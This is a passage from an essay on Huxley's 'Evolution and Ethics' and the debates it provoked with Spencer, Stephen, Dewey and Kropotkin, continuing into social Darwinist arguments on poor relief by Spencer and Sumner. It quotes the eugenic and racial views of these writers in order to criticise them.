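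Romanes lecturers had to avoid religion and politics, and Huxley compared his attempt to follow this rule with an egg-dance. He still touched on politics near the end, when he attacked "the fanatical individualism of our time", whose supporters seriously debated whether a community may force a member to contribute to its upkeep. He named nobody, but he had been criticising Spencer's opposition to state interference since 1871. Blinderman and Joyce's *Jungle versus Garden* (1998) reports that the statistician Karl Pearson had recently listed Huxley himself among the supporters of unlimited competition, which Huxley called a "grave misrepresentation". The New Atlantis' *Evolution and Ethics, Revisited* calls the lecture the classic case against social Darwinism, which applies ideas of struggle and selection to social policy.

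### The search for justice in nature

Huxley began with the qualities that had helped early humans win the struggle for existence. They seized what they could, kept it, and turned ferocious when anyone opposed them. In an organised society, these "ape and tiger" qualities became defects. People now call such impulses sins, punish the resulting acts as crimes, and in extreme cases execute men who would once have been the fittest.

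In 1860, after the death of his young son Noel, Huxley told the clergyman Charles Kingsley that the justice of nature was as clear to him as any scientific fact. By 1893 he thought nature was unjust, because animals suffer although they cannot deserve to, and people suffer as severely for ignorance as for wickedness.

Much of the lecture concerns two ancient attempts to find justice in nature. Indian philosophers explained undeserved suffering by the transmigration of souls, so that a man who had once slandered someone might spend a hundred thousand years as a god and then be born mute. Huxley considered this no less plausible than other defences of the universe. But the philosophers recommended only escape, and ascetics gave up property, family and as much food as they could. The Buddha rejected such extremes and taught benevolence and humility, but his goal was still Nirvana, in which all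 desire ends.

The Stoics of Greece and Rome believed that a perfectly good power ran the universe, so they had to explain evil away. In their maxim "live according to nature," "nature" meant human nature, above all reason, rather than the struggle for existence. They held that reason required them to treat everyone as a fellow citizen. Huxley observed that their ethics could have been the same if they had believed in special creation. They too ended in withdrawal, in a state they called *apatheia*, where desire no longer moves the will.

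This history is somewhat selective. Huxley conceded in a note that many Stoics recommended public life, and that for several centuries the best Roman statesmen leaned towards Stoicism. But his point about the maxim "live according to nature" doesn't depend on how the Stoics ended up. The maxim was good advice for them only because they had already decided which part of nature to follow.

### Thieves, murderers and lichens

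Huxley thought supporters of the "ethics of evolution" were probably right that moral feelings had evolved, but he pointed out that "the immoral sentiments have no less been evolved". The thief and the murderer therefore follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. If whatever helped our ancestors to survive has a claim on us, then theft has a claim as well as honesty. Similarly, Huxley expected that biologists would one day explain how the sense of beauty evolved, but that the explanation would not make anything look more or less beautiful.

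Huxley argued that "fittest" sounds like "best", but what is fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens, diatoms (microscopic algae) and the tiny organisms that turn snow red. If it became hotter, the Thames valley might suit only the animals of a tropical jungle. In neither case would the survivors be better than what they replaced. This was his reply to anyone who might defend evolutionary ethics by arguing that honesty is fitter than theft because it has done more for survival. Huxley had been distinguishing the fittest from the best since 1864, well before Moore used the cooling earth against Spencer.

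Spencer agreed with Huxley about the word "fittest". The philosopher Andrew Seth reported in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893) that Spencer had pointed to one of his own old essays, in which he wrote that the law was not the survival of the "better" or the "stronger". Huxley's example of the lichens therefore refutes anyone who equates fitness with worth, but not Spencer's argument that peaceful conduct is good because it is pleasant.

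Huxley concluded that social progress means "a checking of the cosmic process at every step". The cosmic process was his term for the ceaseless change of the universe, which among living things takes the form of a struggle for existence. The ethical process is the social restraint that replaces it. It requires people to help their competitors instead of treading them down, and its purpose is "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". He said that society makes ethical progress by combating the cosmic process, rather than by imitating it, as individualists wanted, or running away from it, as monks had.

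In *Professor Huxley on Ethics and Cosmic Forces*, a reviewer for The Spectator noticed that Huxley had stated two different aims. Huxley first said that the ethical process aims at the survival of "those who are ethically the best", then spoke of fitting as many as possible to survive. The first aim would require someone to assess people's worth before saving them. A lifeguard who sees a burglar drowning would have to hesitate under the first aim but not the second.

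### Two claims about evolution and virtue

Huxley argues in the lecture that evolution gives us no reason to prefer good to evil. He also makes the stronger claim that virtue is "in all respects" opposed to what brings success in the struggle for existence.

Huxley's claim that success in the struggle for existence does not justify conduct can be true even if he was wrong that virtue works against such success. Suppose that honest people always lived longer than thieves and left more children. A thief who asked why he should be honest would learn only that honesty tends to produce descendants, and he might not want any. Even if he did, his reason to be honest would be self-interest, and it would disappear if theft ever became the better strategy. If thieves always won instead, their success would not justify theft either.

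The stronger claim, that conduct is right because it opposes the struggle for existence, also fails as a moral standard. It would let a man become virtuous by throwing away his food, and he would still be taking his ethics from evolution, by doing the opposite of what it favours. Huxley does not go that far, but he wavers between saying that the cosmic process has "no sort of relation to moral ends" and calling nature "the headquarters of the enemy of ethical nature". These statements are hard to reconcile, because an indifferent nature can be an enemy only in the sense that bad weather is a farmer's enemy. The literary scholar David Goslee (2004), in *Evolution, Ethics, and Equivocation*, reports that an anonymous reviewer in the *Athenæum* noticed the difficulty at the time.

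The stronger claim exaggerates the facts. Seth agreed with Huxley that the origin of a belief and its validity are separate questions, but he pointed out that nature does reward temperance and energy. He thought it offered little support for truthfulness or justice, and that its rewards might change with conditions. Huxley himself, in the lecture, lists sociability among the qualities that brought humans success, and observes that wolves could not hunt in packs if they attacked one another during the chase.

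The claim is more plausible if it applies only to rivals within a society. Huxley later wrote that, other things being equal, the tribes with the best internal order and the most loyal mutual support would survive. Moral restraint would then help the tribe as a whole while limiting competition among its members, much as Darwin had thought. Even within a tribe, a cheat does not always prosper, because his neighbours may find him out. Huxley had granted in a note to the lecture that the ethical process is, strictly speaking, part of evolution, and his critics used this against him.

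In March 1894 Huxley explained his position to a correspondent, Thomas Common, by separating two questions he thought people confused. He said that evolution accounts for morality, but that the principle of evolution cannot serve as an ethical principle. Both claims could be true even if nature were not hostile to virtue.

### The garden and the colony

Huxley reprinted the lecture in *Evolution and Ethics* (1894) with a new introduction, the Prolegomena, that was longer than the lecture. It begins with the view from his study near the Sussex downs. Turf, weeds and gorse covered the land because they were the plants best able to survive there. A few years earlier, he had walled off a small patch, cleared it, and planted fruit, vegetables and flowers. If the gardener left, animals, blight and the native weeds would destroy nearly all of it within a century or two.

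In the wild, hundreds of plants compete for a space that can feed one, and the survivors are those that suit the conditions. A gardener changes the conditions to suit the plants by giving each one enough room, sheltering it from frost and limiting their numbers. He can also improve them by keeping the varieties he likes and destroying the rest. Growers turned wild kale into cabbage this way, which shows that progress can continue without a struggle for existence.

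Some critics had objected that human beings are products of the cosmic process and so cannot oppose it. Huxley answered with the example of a man who pulls both ends of a string to break it. His arms pull against each other, although both get their energy from the same body. This is a good reply, since two effects of one cause can work against each other.

The garden illustrates the weaker claim particularly well. Gorse is fitter than cabbage on the Sussex downs, but no gardener concludes that he ought to replace his cabbages with gorse. The example also shows that Huxley needs a standard other than fitness, because weeds are a problem only for someone who wants to grow other things.

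Huxley next imagines a shipload of English colonists landing in eighteenth-century Tasmania. They clear the land, bring in their own crops and animals, and become both the gardeners and part of the garden. If they are lazy or quarrel, the colony will disappear. They need laws that stop the strong from robbing the weak, and houses, drains and roads that protect everyone from nature.

A society can also have too much self-restraint. Huxley argued that a society which strictly followed the golden rule could not punish a thief, because a thief would most like to be let off. He asked what would become of a garden if the gardener treated the slugs as he would wish to be treated in their place. In *Preface IX*, his preface to the 1894 volume, he said that everyone must find a mean between self-assertion and self-restraint, since a society with too little self-assertion would fall to outside forces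 and one with too much would destroy itself. Like the obligation that Darwin described to Abbott, this argument gives a reason only to people who already want their society to last.

Huxley's analogy between a colony and a walled garden places the native Tasmanians outside the wall, with the weeds. He writes that an efficient administrator would remove the colony's rivals, "whether men, beasts, or plants", but does not discuss whether this would be right. Goslee notes that Huxley had acknowledged in an 1890 letter that British colonists were the main agent of the Tasmanians' extermination. Darwin's account of morality within tribes has the same difficulty with outsiders.

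### Why Huxley rejected the breeding of people

The administrator in the Prolegomena is as far above human beings as they are above cattle. He brings the colonists peace and health, so they multiply until food runs short. If he were guided only by "purely scientific considerations", he would then get rid of the incurably ill, the infirm old, the weak and the excess infants, as a gardener does with surplus plants, and would match the strongest adults for breeding. Huxley thought that many recent schemes for applying evolution to politics assumed that some human government could act as this administrator.

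Huxley first objected that nobody has the necessary judgment. He doubted that even the keenest judge of character could tell which of a hundred boys and girls under fourteen would become useful citizens and which would be stupid, idle or vicious. Many of the relevant qualities appear only in adulthood, when people may already have had children. The same quality can also lead to success or ruin, depending on circumstances. Generosity that does credit to a rich man can make a poor man a pauper, and the daring that makes a financier's fortune might have sent him to the gallows under other conditions.

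Some people thought that poverty was already selecting people as a breeder would, by killing the unfit. Huxley supposed, for the sake of argument, that one person in twenty lived in conditions bad enough to kill them in this way. Because these people had children before they died, and in fact increased faster than the rich, their deaths could have no appreciable effect on the other nineteen. He compared the process to a farmer who leaves the worst fifty of his thousand sheep on a barren common until the weakest starve, and then returns the rest to the flock. He added that even this comparison was too generous, because the poor and the convicted were often neither the weakest nor the worst. Most people in England competed for enjoyment rather than for survival. Huxley thought this competition did some good when it brought capable people to positions of influence, but had little in common with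 natural selection.

His other main objection was that a programme of killing would destroy the feelings that hold society together, such as the affection between parents and children, and the tendency to share other people's feelings and care about their opinion. He wrote that those who got used to removing the weak would, to be consistent, have to "rank medicine among the black arts". They would lose their sympathy, and only self-interest would then restrain them.

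These are mostly arguments that the scheme would fail. They don't establish that it would wrong the people killed, and some would lose their force if there were a reliable test of children's future character. Goslee also points out that the administrator of an overcrowded colony would have to remove some people even if he could not identify the worst, and that he is in this position only because Huxley never considers birth control. Still, the practical objections are strong against anyone who claims that science requires such a policy, because they show that even someone who accepts the goal of improving the population need not accept the policy.

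### Where Huxley got his moral standard

Huxley needed some way to decide which human tendencies to encourage, as a gardener decides what to grow. He says little about this in the lecture. He assumes that people who can make things better have a duty to do so, and that members of a society owe something to those who built it. His comparison with beauty suggests that we simply see that some conduct is good. An Oxford philosophy tutor, reviewing the lecture in "The Romanes Lecture" in the *Oxford Magazine*, therefore called Huxley an intuitionist, and even a believer in a moral law known by reason. Huxley told Romanes that this reviewer was about the only critic who had understood his drift, though he may have meant his argument about evolution.

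Huxley gave a fuller answer in a letter of November 1892 to W. P. Clayton, which Blinderman and Joyce quote. He wrote that moral duty consists in following the rules that contribute to the welfare of society, and that people can discover these rules by observation and experiment. He thought the moral sense comes partly from upbringing and partly from "an innate sense of moral beauty and ugliness", but declined to discuss the origin of the innate part. He added that some people lack it completely, and that if even punishment cannot make them behave, the only remedy is "shutting up, or extirpation". This explains why society would lock up a thief who does not care, but Huxley gives the thief no reason to be honest.

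The Prolegomena makes it harder for Huxley to rely on intuition. He imagines a philosophical drone who sees worker bees toil from the moment they hatch and concludes that they must be obeying an eternal moral principle innate in every bee. A biologist sees a mechanism produced by the struggle for existence, and might say the same about the human sense of moral beauty. Huxley traces conscience to sympathy and to years of praise and blame, and borrows Adam Smith's name for it, the "man within". His account explains how people come to have a conscience but gives them no reason to obey it.

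Seth argued that a consistent naturalist has no moral standard except survival. If new conditions gradually stripped people of their ethical qualities, the naturalist would have no grounds to call the change a decline. Seth concluded that moral goodness must be the purpose of the whole universe. The Catholic biologist St George Mivart used Huxley's lecture to argue that conscience was a divine gift. Both went further than the problem requires. A doctor can think it bad that a patient is in pain without believing that the universe aims at health, and Huxley could have said the same about suffering in general. Huxley would have needed to defend that judgment, but Seth would also have needed to explain why a purpose of the universe should bind anyone.

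Goslee sees a version of Hume's point about "is" and "ought" in the passage on the thief and the murderer, but finds it hard to say how aware Huxley was of the philosophical subtleties. He thinks the lecture covertly relies on moral idealism, and that the Prolegomena retreats towards a naturalism in which people's desires set the goal. He cites as evidence of the retreat a letter of December 1894, in which Huxley proposed to study how people will behave and to leave "the problem of 'ought'" for later. Michael Helfand traced Huxley's ethics to his politics, and argued in 1977 that the ethics served paternalistic capitalism and the British empire. Huxley's treatment of Tasmania gives this some support, although a political motive would not make his argument wrong. The biologist George C. Williams later defended the opposition between ethics and evolution, and thought Huxley should have gone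 further and called nature immoral.

Someone can accept Huxley's weaker claim, that evolution fails to distinguish good from evil, without knowing what does distinguish them. But Huxley also told people to combat the cosmic process, and to justify that he needed a standard of good and evil. The best candidate in his writings is the welfare of society, which he assumed his audience already cared about.

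## Stephen, Dewey and Kropotkin: cooperation as part of nature

Huxley's critics could find their best argument in an endnote to his own Romanes Lecture. He conceded there that social life and the ethical process are, strictly speaking, "part and parcel of the general process of evolution". He wrote that countless animals and plants live in groups because it gives them an immense advantage. Queens, workers and drones have different roles in a beehive, and some birds and mammals seem to stay together because they like one another's company. Even in these simple societies, love and fear make each member give up some of its will. A rudimentary ethical process therefore begins to check the struggle for existence among animals. Huxley compared this process to the governor of a steam engine, which is part of the engine and limits its speed.

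This is note 20 in Huxley's *Collected Essays*, but his contemporaries cite it as note 19, its number when the lecture first appeared. The biologist George Romanes, who had founded the lecture series, apparently thought the point deserved more prominence. Huxley replied in April 1893 that he agreed "from the point of view of the complete argument". But he had enlarged the final pages, and he feared an open conflict with both religious orthodoxy and Spencer.

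Huxley clashed with Spencer anyway. In an 1893 letter to the *Athenæum*, Spencer complained that the view Huxley conceded in the note was Spencer's own. Seth reports that he also asked what could have produced ethical man, if not the cosmic process. Spencer had some right to be annoyed, since *The Data of Ethics* had traced conduct in a continuous line from infusoria to human beings.

Seth thought this victory was too easy. If "nature" means everything that exists, it includes burglary as well as ethics. Huxley therefore concedes very little in his note. He could still hold that the processes that shaped animals before societies existed often favor behavior that societies punish. Spencer himself wrote of an "ethical check" on the struggle for existence and of a duty to mitigate the evils it causes, which sounds much like Huxley.

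Other critics went further and argued that Huxley had drawn the line between nature and ethics in the wrong place.

### Stephen on wolves, sheep and mothers

Leslie Stephen, a literary critic and historian of ideas, had published his own evolutionary account of morality in 1882. He replied to Huxley in August 1893 in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*. He thought it unfair to call a wolf ruthless, because a wolf knows no more about a sheep's feelings than a man knows about an oyster's.

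Stephen described the mutual dependence of species as "a system of tacit alliances". He contrasted it with the way people imagined the struggle for existence, as a fighting cockpit in which the wolves eat all the sheep and then one another, until there is "one big wolf with all the others inside him". Wolves need sheep, and sheep need grass. If the wolves ate every sheep and the sheep ate all the grass, all three would disappear.

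"Alliance" overstates the relationship, since an individual sheep gains nothing from being eaten. Stephen suggested, however, that wolves might make sheep in general better climbers. He made a similar argument about pigs, which he said had a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon.

His example of parental care is much better. A bird that deserts her nest escapes many dangers, but if every bird did so, the species would not last a generation. A mother and her young are in the closest possible alliance, with no struggle between them. Stephen called her care "de facto altruism", because the bird may not know she is helping anyone.

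Stephen thought human morality had grown out of such arrangements in two stages. First, people noticed that they benefit from peace. Stephen explained that he did not scalp the first man he met in the street because he did not expect the man to scalp him. He considered this only prudence, and thought morality proper begins with sympathy, when people want others to be happy. A human mother does what an animal mother does, but she does it because it helps her children. That benefit was once only the cause of the behavior and has now become the motive. Stephen concluded that morality develops the older process and does not reverse it.

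Seth picked up on Stephen's remark that sympathy involves "a new principle", which Seth had supposed was what evolutionists were most anxious not to admit. Stephen could answer that an old kind of conduct can acquire a new motive without any break in nature. This answer works well for maternal care, but less well for sending money to strangers abroad, because no animal was already doing that for other reasons.

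Huxley wrote to Stephen in October 1894, in a letter printed in Huxley's *Letters and Diary 1894*, that he saw no "real difference between us", except that Stephen was charitable enough to overlook the immorality of the cosmos because it had produced morality in one small corner.

### Vigour as a test of moral rules

Stephen also argued that a society needs morality to succeed. He thought the most important quality a people can have in the struggle for existence is the ability to organise itself, which requires justice and mutual confidence. A more moral people would therefore fare better in that struggle.

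So far this is a fairly plausible claim about history. But Stephen then considered that it might be false, and asked how any quality that really weakened a race could "properly be called moral". He said he would repudiate any rule of conduct that had this effect. His bridge premise is that a rule has authority only if it keeps the race vigorous. This premise makes the historical claim true by definition, because if nothing that weakens a people counts as moral, no historical evidence could show that morality weakened a people.

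Stephen applied the premise to charity. When William Booth, the founder of the Salvation Army, was raising money for a scheme to rescue the urban poor, Stephen wrote that before subscribing he would ask whether it would increase the number of "helpless hangers-on". He thought the answer settled whether supporting the scheme was right, as well as whether it was wise. He counted sympathy in a charity's favour, but he put the effect on the population first.

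Stephen was gentler about sickly children. He argued that the struggle for existence justifies preserving a delicate child, because the child may turn out to be a Newton or a Keats and will probably be too feeble to have children of his own. But very few delicate children turn out to be that gifted. If a doctor knew that a child would live for another forty years but discover nothing and write no poems, Stephen's argument would give no reason to treat the child.

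### Dewey on the gardener

The American philosopher John Dewey responded to Huxley's lecture in an 1898 essay also called *Evolution and Ethics*. He accepted Huxley's comparison of society to a garden and agreed that both need constant work, but he denied that the gardener is at war with nature. A gardener who waters vegetables on a dry slope uses one part of nature to control another. The vegetables and the water are foreign to that slope, but not to nature as a whole.

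Dewey thought Huxley had made a similar mistake about the "ape and tiger" impulses. He argued that they become good or bad only through how people train them. Courage, persistence and initiative are all forms of self-assertion. Our impulses suit conditions that have partly disappeared, so we have to adapt them to present ones. Dewey compared this to animals' first move onto land, when water became one condition of life among many. He joked that "an embryonic Huxley" might have concluded that animals' future depended on combating the process that had kept them alive.

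Dewey also found an inconsistency in Huxley's argument. Huxley believed that the struggle for existence had largely ended within civilised society, yet he called it a tenacious enemy of ethics that people would have to go on fighting. Dewey asked why anyone should spend so much energy on an enemy that was already dead.

Dewey's main argument was about the word "fit". Huxley had used lichens to show that fitness depends on conditions. Dewey replied that for human beings the conditions include society, with its habits, demands and ideals. A man who takes whatever he wants may do well where nobody can stop him, but badly where there are neighbours, courts and police. Dewey concluded that the fittest "with respect to the whole of the conditions" is the best, and that "the unfit is practically the anti-social".

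Dewey extended the idea of selection in the same way. He saw no difference in principle between natural selection and the way public opinion and education encourage some acts and discourage others within a single lifetime. The two do differ, as Morley had pointed out to Darwin, because people do not inherit customs biologically. But Dewey's comparison explains how a society can change conduct much faster than selection among inherited traits could.

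Dewey's definition of the fit makes it hard to count reformers as fit. In a slave-owning state, a slave-catcher meets the demands of his society very well, and his neighbours will call an abolitionist antisocial. Dewey answered that society keeps changing and that anyone fitted only to the present "is sure to go under". But on that view the abolitionist is fit only if abolition is on its way, and a man who correctly foresees a dictatorship would show his fitness by joining its party early. Dewey plainly admired people who give up comfort and reputation to obtain "some needed reform", but we cannot work out from fitness which reforms are needed.

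### Kropotkin in Siberia

Peter Kropotkin, a Russian prince, geographer and anarchist, had begun replying to Huxley before the Romanes Lecture. He was answering Huxley's 1888 essay *The Struggle for Existence in Human Society*, which compared the animal world to a gladiators' show where the strongest, swiftest and most cunning "live to fight another day". Huxley wrote that early human life was "a continual free fight" and that, outside the family, a war of each against all was the normal state.

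Huxley called nature non-moral and thought that society existed to limit the struggle for existence, but that population growth would keep reviving it. Britain had 36 million people, gained more than 300,000 a year and could not grow half its own food. Even in a perfectly virtuous society with exactly enough to eat, he wrote, ten more mouths would leave somebody short of food.

In September 1890, Kropotkin published the first of a series of articles in response. Kinna notes in *Kropotkin and Huxley* that Kropotkin credited the Russian biologist Karl Kessler with the idea behind them. Kessler had lectured in 1880 on what he called the law of mutual aid. He did not deny the struggle for existence, but he thought cooperation within a species did more for its progress.

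Kropotkin travelled through eastern Siberia and northern Manchuria as a young man in the 1860s. In *Mutual Aid*, the book that grew out of the articles, Kropotkin (1902) recalled being impressed by how severely animals there had to struggle against the climate, which killed them in enormous numbers. He was also impressed that, even in the few places where animals were abundant, he could not find the bitter competition within a species that most Darwinists considered the main cause of evolution, although he was "eagerly looking for it". He saw birds migrate in huge flocks, and thousands of deer gather from a vast area to cross the Amur ahead of the snow.

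He also noticed that horses and cattle came out of a hungry season weak and unhealthy, and inferred that no species could improve through such ordeals. This doesn't follow. The horses that survive a bad winter may be thin in spring, but if those with thick coats survived more often, the next generation of foals will have thicker coats. Competition also doesn't require fighting. Two deer that never meet are still competing if one is better at finding food under the snow. Kropotkin's observations are good evidence that animals of the same species often live together peacefully, but weaker evidence that they don't compete.

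### From ants to lifeboats

*Mutual Aid* has two chapters on animals and six on humans. In the animal chapters, Kropotkin collected examples from naturalists' reports and his own experience. Wolves hunt in packs. An eagle that found a dead horse on the steppe called others to share it. Marmots and their relatives live in large villages, and Kropotkin cited the souslik, a ground squirrel whose colonies survived in South Russia although farmers killed some ten million every year. Other species avoid competition by migrating, hibernating or storing food.

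Some of Kropotkin's examples are doubtful. At the Brighton Aquarium in 1882, he spent a long time watching several horseshoe crabs push at another that had fallen on its back in a corner of the tank. He was sure they were trying to rescue it. They may have been, but crabs pushing at whatever was in their way would have looked much the same. His example of ants is more convincing. A well-fed ant regurgitates food for hungry members of her colony, and the others may treat an ant that refuses as an enemy.

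Kropotkin's chapters on humans begin with peoples whom Huxley would have described as living in a continual free fight. Kropotkin pointed out that hunters and gatherers lived in bands and clans with strict rules about sharing. At a feast on the Yukon, one family gave away guns, furs and blankets, and then the clothes they were wearing. They told their guests that they were now the poorest people there but had won their friendship. Later chapters describe villages that held land in common and medieval guilds whose members supported one another in sickness. Kropotkin ended with his own time, citing lifeboat crews on the English coast who risked their lives for strangers.

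Kropotkin attributed such conduct to a feeling broader than love, a solidarity that animals and people had developed over a very long period of living together. A man who runs with a bucket to a burning house may not know the owner, so he need not be acting out of love.

As history, this is a useful correction to Huxley's essay. Early people did not live alone or fight everyone outside their families. Kropotkin admitted that he was describing only one factor in evolution, and that individuals also assert themselves against their groups. But he went beyond description at the end of the animal chapters, where he told his readers that nature teaches them to avoid competition and to combine.

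### Kropotkin's unfinished ethics

Kropotkin spent much of his later life trying to turn this lesson into a moral theory, but died in 1921 before finishing it. In *Ethics* (1924), Kropotkin starts from Darwin's account of conscience and treats the social instinct as the origin of morality. He thought early people had learned courage, self-sacrifice and parental devotion partly by watching animals. Most of the book is a history of what other philosophers taught. He planned a second volume on the bases and aims of a "realistic" ethics, but left only essays, drafts and notes for it.

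A reviewer for The Spectator (1925) pieced together Kropotkin's own view from remarks at the ends of chapters. It had three elements: the social instinct, a sense of justice, and the capacity for self-sacrifice that grows out of both. The reviewer was amused to find a Trinity in the work of a lifelong enemy of religion. He also complained that Kropotkin treated justice as inherent in human reason, an idea the reviewer considered as metaphysical as anything in Plato.

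The second complaint matters more. An instinct for mutual aid may lead a man to help his neighbours drive out a newcomer. Kropotkin needed justice to explain why the man shouldn't. But if justice gets its authority from reason, it does not get it from the survival of cooperative animals.

Kropotkin also misremembered Huxley's argument. In *Justice and Morality*, the text of a talk he had given in England, he wrote that Huxley had astonished his friends by denying that morality could have a natural origin. Huxley had denied only that evolution could serve as a moral principle, and Kropotkin's evidence that animals help one another is irrelevant to that claim.

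### The same bridge premise

According to the argument from cooperation, animals and people cooperate because cooperation helped them to survive, so we ought to cooperate. Stephen, Dewey and Kropotkin had better facts than the writers who saw only fighting in nature, and most readers will prefer their conclusion. But their argument keeps the bridge premise of the argument from survival, that we have a moral reason to do whatever helped survival, and this premise would support Huxley's thief as well.

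One way to test whether a writer relies on this premise is to change the facts. Suppose Kropotkin had found the competition he was looking for in Siberia, and had seen the deer on the Amur trampling one another to reach the bank. It is hard to believe that he would have come home in favour of competition. He would probably have said, with Huxley, that people should do better than deer, because his belief that cooperation is good did not depend on how deer behave.

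The three writers showed that selection does not always favour selfishness. Stephen's example of the nesting bird is enough to refute Huxley's stronger claim about virtue and success, because a bird that abandons her eggs leaves no young to inherit the habit. Stephen and Kropotkin were less able to explain how selection could favour helping unrelated animals that do nothing in return. They often appealed to the good of the species, and biologists did not have a more exact theory until the 1960s.

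This result has some moral use. An employer who says he has to be ruthless because nature rewards nothing else is wrong about nature. Correcting him removes his excuse, but doesn't yet give him a reason to treat his workers well.

### Cooperation against outsiders

Cooperation can also make a group more dangerous to everyone else, as Darwin had said of tribes. Dewey made this point without seeming to notice that it was a problem. Some people assumed that strictly applying the struggle for existence would mean killing the weak. To show otherwise, Dewey imagined the leader of an early tribe arguing that it should keep its sick and aged members alive. Caring for them would teach the tribe foresight and thrift, bind its members so closely that less caring groups could not withstand them, and eventually make them "the most skilled in warfare".

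The speech is clever and may even describe something that happened, but the leader's reason for protecting a sick old man is that it will help the tribe defeat its neighbours, who have old people too. He would no longer have this reason if nursing the old ever lost the tribe more battles than it won.

Stephen accepted this side of cooperation more openly. He wrote that the most civilised races were "also the most formidable in war". He called the methods by which Spaniards and Englishmen had exterminated Native Americans detestable, but he also asked whether a country was better with a million "red men" or twenty million "civilised whites", and clearly expected his readers to choose the second. He added that everyone who had lived in America a hundred years earlier would be dead by now in any case, but the same reasoning would excuse any murder committed at that time. He wanted Europeans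 to give "inferior races" a chance to find a place, and to supplant those that were unfit for any "with the least possible severity". By his test of vigour, needless cruelty to these people could be wrong, but they had no claim to keep their land.

Kropotkin saw most clearly that people who cooperate within a group may still mistreat outsiders. He wrote that tribal peoples had one morality for members and another for outsiders, that a tribe might admire revolting cruelty in war, and that this double standard had lasted into modern times. He also blamed the medieval cities for shutting out the surrounding peasants. He hoped that people would gradually extend mutual aid from the clan to all of humanity, and the lifeboat crews he described show that they sometimes do. A war party needs many of the same qualities as a lifeboat crew, including courage, trust and a willingness to die for one's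 companions, but Kropotkin admired the crews because they used these qualities to save strangers.

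## Poor relief, eugenics and war: policies defended as natural selection

Leslie Stephen asked whether William Booth's scheme would add to the number of "helpless hangers-on", joining an argument about poor relief that was older than Darwin's theory. Others used similar reasoning to defend compulsory sterilisation and war. Critics call these arguments social Darwinism, a name that hardly anyone has accepted for their own views. The arguments appeal to evolution, but they also depend on premises about taxes, liberty, class or nationality, which often had more influence on the policy.

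### Spencer and the poor law

In nineteenth-century England, parishes taxed property to support their paupers. Spencer argued for abolishing this system in *Social Statics* (1851). He published the book eight years before *On the Origin of Species*, and had not yet coined "survival of the fittest".

Spencer's most notorious argument begins with grazing animals. Predators kill those that are too old to enjoy life and weed out "the sickly, the malformed, and the least fleet or powerful", which keeps the herd well adapted and therefore happy. Spencer believed that a similar discipline was improving humanity. He admitted that it seems hard for a sick labourer to go without, or for widows and orphans to struggle to stay alive, but he thought these hardships were "full of the highest beneficence" for humanity as a whole. He argued that society was "constantly excreting its unhealthy, imbecile,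 slow, vacillating, faithless members", and that the poor law interfered by encouraging the reckless to have children and making it harder for the prudent to afford any. In a later chapter, he wrote that when people are too defective to survive, "it is best they should die".

Spencer also thought that hardship was gradually teaching people to work steadily and to give up small pleasures now for larger ones later. He argued that relief reduced this hardship, so people would lose some of the adaptation and have to suffer again to regain it. He assumed, as he did in his later ethics, that acquired habits are inherited.

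Spencer hoped that a human race fit for life in society would survive. His bridge premise was that we ought to accept suffering now to prevent greater suffering later. He compared defenders of the poor law to a surgeon who lets a patient die to spare him the pain of an operation. One can accept that premise without a theory of evolution. The evolutionary part of his argument is the claim that relief makes future generations less capable, which holds only if paupers are poor largely because of defects that their children will share.

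Spencer himself undermined that claim earlier in the same chapter, where he complained that nine people in ten lived on the earth only by permission of those who claimed to own it, and called parish relief "hush-money". If landowners had robbed most of the population, being poor was weak evidence of being unfit.

Most of the chapter opposes poor relief on grounds other than selection. Spencer argues that a government may only protect people's freedom, and so wrongs a taxpayer when it takes his money to feed someone else. He asks those who believe in a right to maintenance whether they mean potatoes and a mud cabin or meat and malt liquor every day. He claims that the food a pauper eats would otherwise have gone to a workman as wages, so relief only moves hunger from one person to another. He also argues that compulsory charity weakens sympathy, and gives the example of a citizen who pays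 his poor rate with a scowl and then tells a beggar to apply to the parish.

Spencer wanted people to act on their sympathy privately. He approved of charity that helped "men to help themselves", and said the victims of accidents and fraud deserved it. Even a spendthrift could have another chance once he had suffered enough to learn his lesson. *Spencer on Poverty* (Liberty Matters, 2014) points out that such remarks directly follow both passages that critics usually quote against him, and faults the critics for leaving them out. It also concedes that Spencer sounds cold and grudging, and that in a later essay, "The Coming Slavery", he implied that most of the poor had only themselves to blame.

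Spencer's support for private charity shows that selection had little to do with his opposition to parish relief. Food from a neighbour keeps a reckless man alive and able to have children just as well as food from the parish, so if the effect on the race were the reason to stop relief, it would count against both. Spencer admitted that private charity slowed adaptation a little, but thought the benefits usually outweighed this. He called help "pure evil" only when it broke what he called the law of equal freedom, under which everyone may do as he likes so long as he leaves others the same freedom. Parish relief breaks that law because the parish takes the money by force, and it would break it even if selection had never occurred.

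### Sumner's forgotten man

William Graham Sumner, a former clergyman who taught sociology at Yale, made similar arguments in the United States. In *The Challenge of Facts*, an essay against socialism, he told readers that they could choose only between "liberty, inequality, survival of the fittest" and "not-liberty, equality, survival of the unfittest".

By "the fittest" Sumner meant people who work hard and save, who need not be the fittest in the biological sense. He complained that poor laws tend to produce "a large population, sunk in misery". If so, the people he called unfit were leaving plenty of descendants. He wanted to preserve a smaller and more comfortable society that rewarded thrift, because he believed justice means letting each person keep the fruits of his own labour and self-denial. That idea of justice does not depend on biology.

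Bannister (2006), in *Social Darwinism*, traces Sumner's argument to Thomas Malthus, who held that population tends to outgrow the food supply. Sumner had met the idea early, in Harriet Martineau's stories, and knew little about Darwin when he began writing about the survival of the fittest. He dropped the phrase after it had caused him trouble for a few years. He knew that fitness does not measure worth, and remarked that "rattlesnakes may survive where horses perish".

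In *What Social Classes Owe to Each Other* (1883), Sumner argued mainly from fairness to taxpayers. He described most philanthropy as a scheme in which A and B decide what C shall do for D. C is the "Forgotten Man", who works, pays his debts and asks for nothing. In one of Sumner's examples, a policeman picks a drunkard out of the gutter, and a sober workman pays part of the policeman's wages. Sumner argued that even a millionaire who gives a dollar to a beggar takes it from a labourer, because he could have invested it and so paid it to the labourer.

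In the same book, Sumner wrote that a "drunkard in the gutter is just where he ought to be", because nature removes things that have outlived their usefulness. Two chapters later he insisted that political economy contains no "ought", just as chemistry contains no instruction to mix things. The later claim is right, and his remark about the drunkard contradicts it.

Sumner did think people should help one another. He imagined a passer-by who lectures on gravity to a man pinned under a fallen tree. Sumner wrote that the victim was probably careless, but that we all are, and any of us may be under the tree tomorrow. This is a good reason to lift the tree, and it seems an equally good reason to help the drunkard. Sumner would answer that a passer-by may help at his own expense, so the question is again who pays for the help.

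### From Galton to Carrie Buck

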